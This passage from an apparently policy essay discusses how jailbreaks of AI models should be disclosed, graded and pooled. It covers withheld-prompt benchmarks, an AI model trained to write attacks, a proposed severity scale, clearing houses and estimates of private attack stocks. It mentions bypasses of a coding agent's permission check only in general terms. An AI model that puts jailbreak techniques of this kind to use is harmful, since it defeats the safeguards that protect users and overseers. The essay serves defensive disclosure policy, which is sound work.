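Publishing a flaw in ordinary software becomes much safer on a clear date, when the fix is released. A jailbreak often has no such date, because the developer makes it less likely to work instead of removing its cause.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, explains that better training data can bring a defence closer to the right boundary but cannot make it perfect, because no model generalises perfectly. Attackers can keep looking for gaps, but CNAS thinks developers can strengthen their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

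Anthropic says its new filter for Fable 5 may still let through a few answers to the technique Amazon reported, but that these answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. For a more dangerous jailbreak, blocking 99% of attempts might not be enough. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt is independent, someone who can try 100 times without being caught has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

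The developer also has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably innocent so that an attack has to get past a wide safety margin before it reaches anything dangerous. It could widen the margin in response to a new jailbreak and later narrow it when customers complain. The jailbreak might then work again, even though the company had recorded it as fixed.

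Disclosure is also difficult when one attack works on several companies' models. Suppose a jailbreak works on three models. The first company blocks it in two weeks, the second takes four months, and the third has no channel for reports. Publishing after two weeks exposes users of the other two models, but a finder who waits for all three companies to block the attack may never publish, especially if one of the models is open-weight.

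Ordinary software flaws can affect several companies too, and the industry has coordinators for them. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988 it has taken reports, helped the affected companies prepare fixes and then published advisories. A company cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely by refusing to cooperate. Jailbreaks have no established coordinator of this kind.

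### Publishing results without the attack

Many researchers publish what an attack achieved but not the prompts they used. This warns the public about a weakness and gives developers a reason to fix it, but how much protection withholding the prompts provides depends on what else the researchers release.

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, published only some details of its jailbreak tests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with harmful requests in their original form and rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. Rewriting the requests raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. They published the types of attack, the scoring method and the results, but withheld the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings. They consulted industry partners before publishing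 and let approved auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence.

MLCommons also withheld the attacks to stop developers from tuning their models to pass the test. It took the techniques from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing new ones. It is therefore mostly withholding specific examples of known techniques, and its collection does not suggest that private knowledge of techniques is far ahead of published research.

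In *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three leading models using an AI model trained to write attacks, which jailbroke them in four of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the scoring records, the code and, according to the paper, the attacking model. Anyone able to run that model could produce new prompts of the same kind, so withholding the original ones may not protect much.

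A paper ends any private lead on a technique if it explains the technique well enough for other experts to use, even if every prompt stays private. If it reports only that a secret jailbreak succeeded 80% of the time, outsiders learn that a weakness exists but are no closer to having the attack.

Researchers could also make it easier to measure leads later. When they find an attack, they could publish a hash of a file containing the prompt, the date and a long random number, and release the file once it is safe to do so. Anyone could then check that the file matches the hash, which would prove that the researchers had the prompt by the date they posted the hash. The random number would prevent people from guessing the contents, as someone did with the title of Anthropic's paper on the quantum algorithm.

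### A common scale for severity

Developers often grade the jailbreaks they receive by private rules, so a finding that one company considers serious may hardly interest another. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published in July 2026, would give them common criteria. Graders score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many different harmful tasks it works on (breadth), how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it (discoverability).

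The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Graders may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no prospect of a fix, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if it has produced something exceptionally harmful, such as a serious new flaw in widely used software.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1 (5 × 5 × 5). A developer with 100 private jailbreaks at level 1 would have a smaller practical advantage than a criminal group with one at level 4. A count of private attacks is therefore much more informative if it includes their levels.

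The scale also measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

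A developer could therefore grade a private jailbreak on Anthropic's scale when it arrives and again every few months. The date the capability gain reached zero would show when the holder's practical advantage ended, even if nobody had published the jailbreak. Anthropic designed the scale to help companies and governments decide how urgently to respond, and has not proposed publishing these repeated grades.

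The idea has since spread to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws. A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare, but companies would still have a reason to choose low scores if they kept grading reports about their own models.

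### Proposals for a common channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to prepare a fix, after which the finder could publish an account of the work and take credit for it. The developers would also fund a reward for the finder.

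Other proposals would tell different people:

| Proposal | Who would learn of an attack first | What the public would learn, and when | Data it could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clearing house | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | A general account after the embargo, and regular statistics | Number and severity of jailbreaks, time to fix, duplicates across companies |
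| FLARE-AI reports to CERT/CC | CERT/CC, then the affected developers | An advisory, usually after a fix | Dates of reports and advisories |
| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Nothing, unless members choose to publish | Overlap between companies' private collections |
| Central government intake | Government agencies | Whatever the government releases | Duplicates and severity, probably for officials only |
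| Common severity scale | Whoever the developer already tells | Any ratings the developer publishes | Practical advantage, and how fast it shrinks |

FLARE-AI is the most developed option for independent researchers. A group from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and three other American universities released this open-source tool in July 2026, and it sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. Researchers can therefore use it to report an attack that affects several companies in one place. But the tool is at an early stage, and developers do not have to respond. CERT/CC's usual method also relies on companies having a fix, so it will probably suit attacks on agents better than general jailbreaks.

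In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement between its members. A member that learns of a jailbreak can warn the others without telling the public, which solves part of the problem of attacks that work on several models. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the Forum or give new rights to people who find attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to publish how much they use it.

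An estimate of private knowledge should also count each shared technique only once. If three developers each have ten private techniques, eight of which all three have in common because they shared them, they hold 14 different techniques between them (8 + 2 + 2 + 2). An outsider who added up the three collections would get 30, more than double the true number.

CNAS wants the American government to collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and decide how to respond. It also proposes monthly meetings between AI developers, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute. Regular reports might prevent another rushed decision like the suspension of Fable 5.

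The NSA has long experience of finding and keeping attacks, but it also collects intelligence. If it received details of unfixed jailbreaks, it could be tempted to use them, and a researcher in another country might prefer not to report at all. The same worry applies to a clearing house that notifies government bodies, unless its rules specify which bodies it notifies and what they may do with the reports. Any central collection of working attacks would also attract thieves, as the NSA's hacking tools did.

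Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to act without waiting for a clearing house. They ask developers to accept reports all year round, publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in its published statistics. Confidentiality agreements would let finders warn governments and other affected developers.

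### What the records could show

A developer that runs a reporting programme already has most of the information needed to improve estimates of hidden attacks. It knows when each report arrived, whether the report matched an earlier one and when the developer responded. It could publish all of this without revealing any prompts.

Duplicates would show how quickly people find the same technique. Suppose a clearing house receives 60 reports in its first year, and 12 of them describe techniques it already has:

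1. It has received 48 different techniques. If they arrived evenly through the year, it has held each for an average of six months, or 288 technique-months in total.
2. There were 12 rediscoveries in that time, a rate of 12 ÷ 288, or about 0.042 a month. On average, a second person therefore finds a technique 24 months after the first.
3. The estimate for a developer's hidden stock assumed that outsiders would take 12 months to publish a technique. If 24 months is closer to the truth, and models still change enough to defeat a technique after an average of 12, each lasts eight months in the stock instead of six. A developer that finds ten a year would have about 6.7 private techniques instead of five.

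This calculation treats a second report as if it were a publication. People who report attacks do not always publish them, so the true time could be longer. It could also be shorter if many people find a technique and don't report it.

A bounty programme's terms can reduce the number of duplicate reports it receives. OpenAI's April bounty promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, and Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Researchers who suspect that someone else was first have less reason to send a report, so the records will miss some rediscoveries.

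Other rules can make the number of duplicates too high. While Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission check, it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the same fix would cover them. Two such reports could describe quite different techniques. If six of the 12 duplicates in the example were of this kind, the clearing house would have received 54 different techniques and six rediscoveries. The average time to rediscovery would be 54 months (54 × 6 ÷ 6) instead of 24. Herr and colleagues had to check Chrome's duplicates by hand for a similar reason. A clearing house would need a written rule for when two jailbreaks are the same.

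Researchers could also apply capture-recapture to lists from two companies to estimate how many techniques neither had received. The estimate would be too low if the same people reported to both companies.

Records of how long developers take to fix attacks would help researchers decide when to publish. The calculations for the publication rule assumed that a developer needs six months to prepare a defence. With an average of 12 months to rediscovery, this gave a 51% chance that a state agency would have the attack before the defence was ready. If developers needed only one month, the chance would fall to about 26%, which would strengthen the case for waiting to publish. Developers would have to agree on what counts as a fix, for example a filter that stops the reported technique and a set of close variations at least 99% of the time.

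The most useful records would be dated accounts of private discoveries that their holders later release, because outsiders could use them to calculate lead times directly. A report proves only that the finder had the attack by the day they sent it. Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI, for example, shows that he had a universal jailbreak in October 2025 but not when he found it. A programme could ask finders for the date of discovery and evidence for it, such as saved conversations with the model.

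A company would also have to release its records on a fixed schedule. If it waited until outsiders had found each attack, the records would leave out the longest leads. At the end of 2028, for example, it could publish the date and general type of every report it received in 2026, including those that nobody had rediscovered. It could withhold the details of any attack that was still dangerous and mark that attack as unpublished. Researchers could then use survival analysis on the records, as Ablon and Bogart did with software exploits.

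Such records could improve the estimate for a state agency, though they would not reveal what the agency had found. A technique leaves an agency's secret stock when outsiders publish it or when it stops working, and the current estimate uses a guess of three years for each of these events. If the records showed that outsiders usually found a technique within one year, the average time in the stock would fall from 18 months to nine, and the estimated stock would fall from 7.5 techniques to 3.75. The true fall could be smaller, because the agency's techniques might be unusually hard to find.
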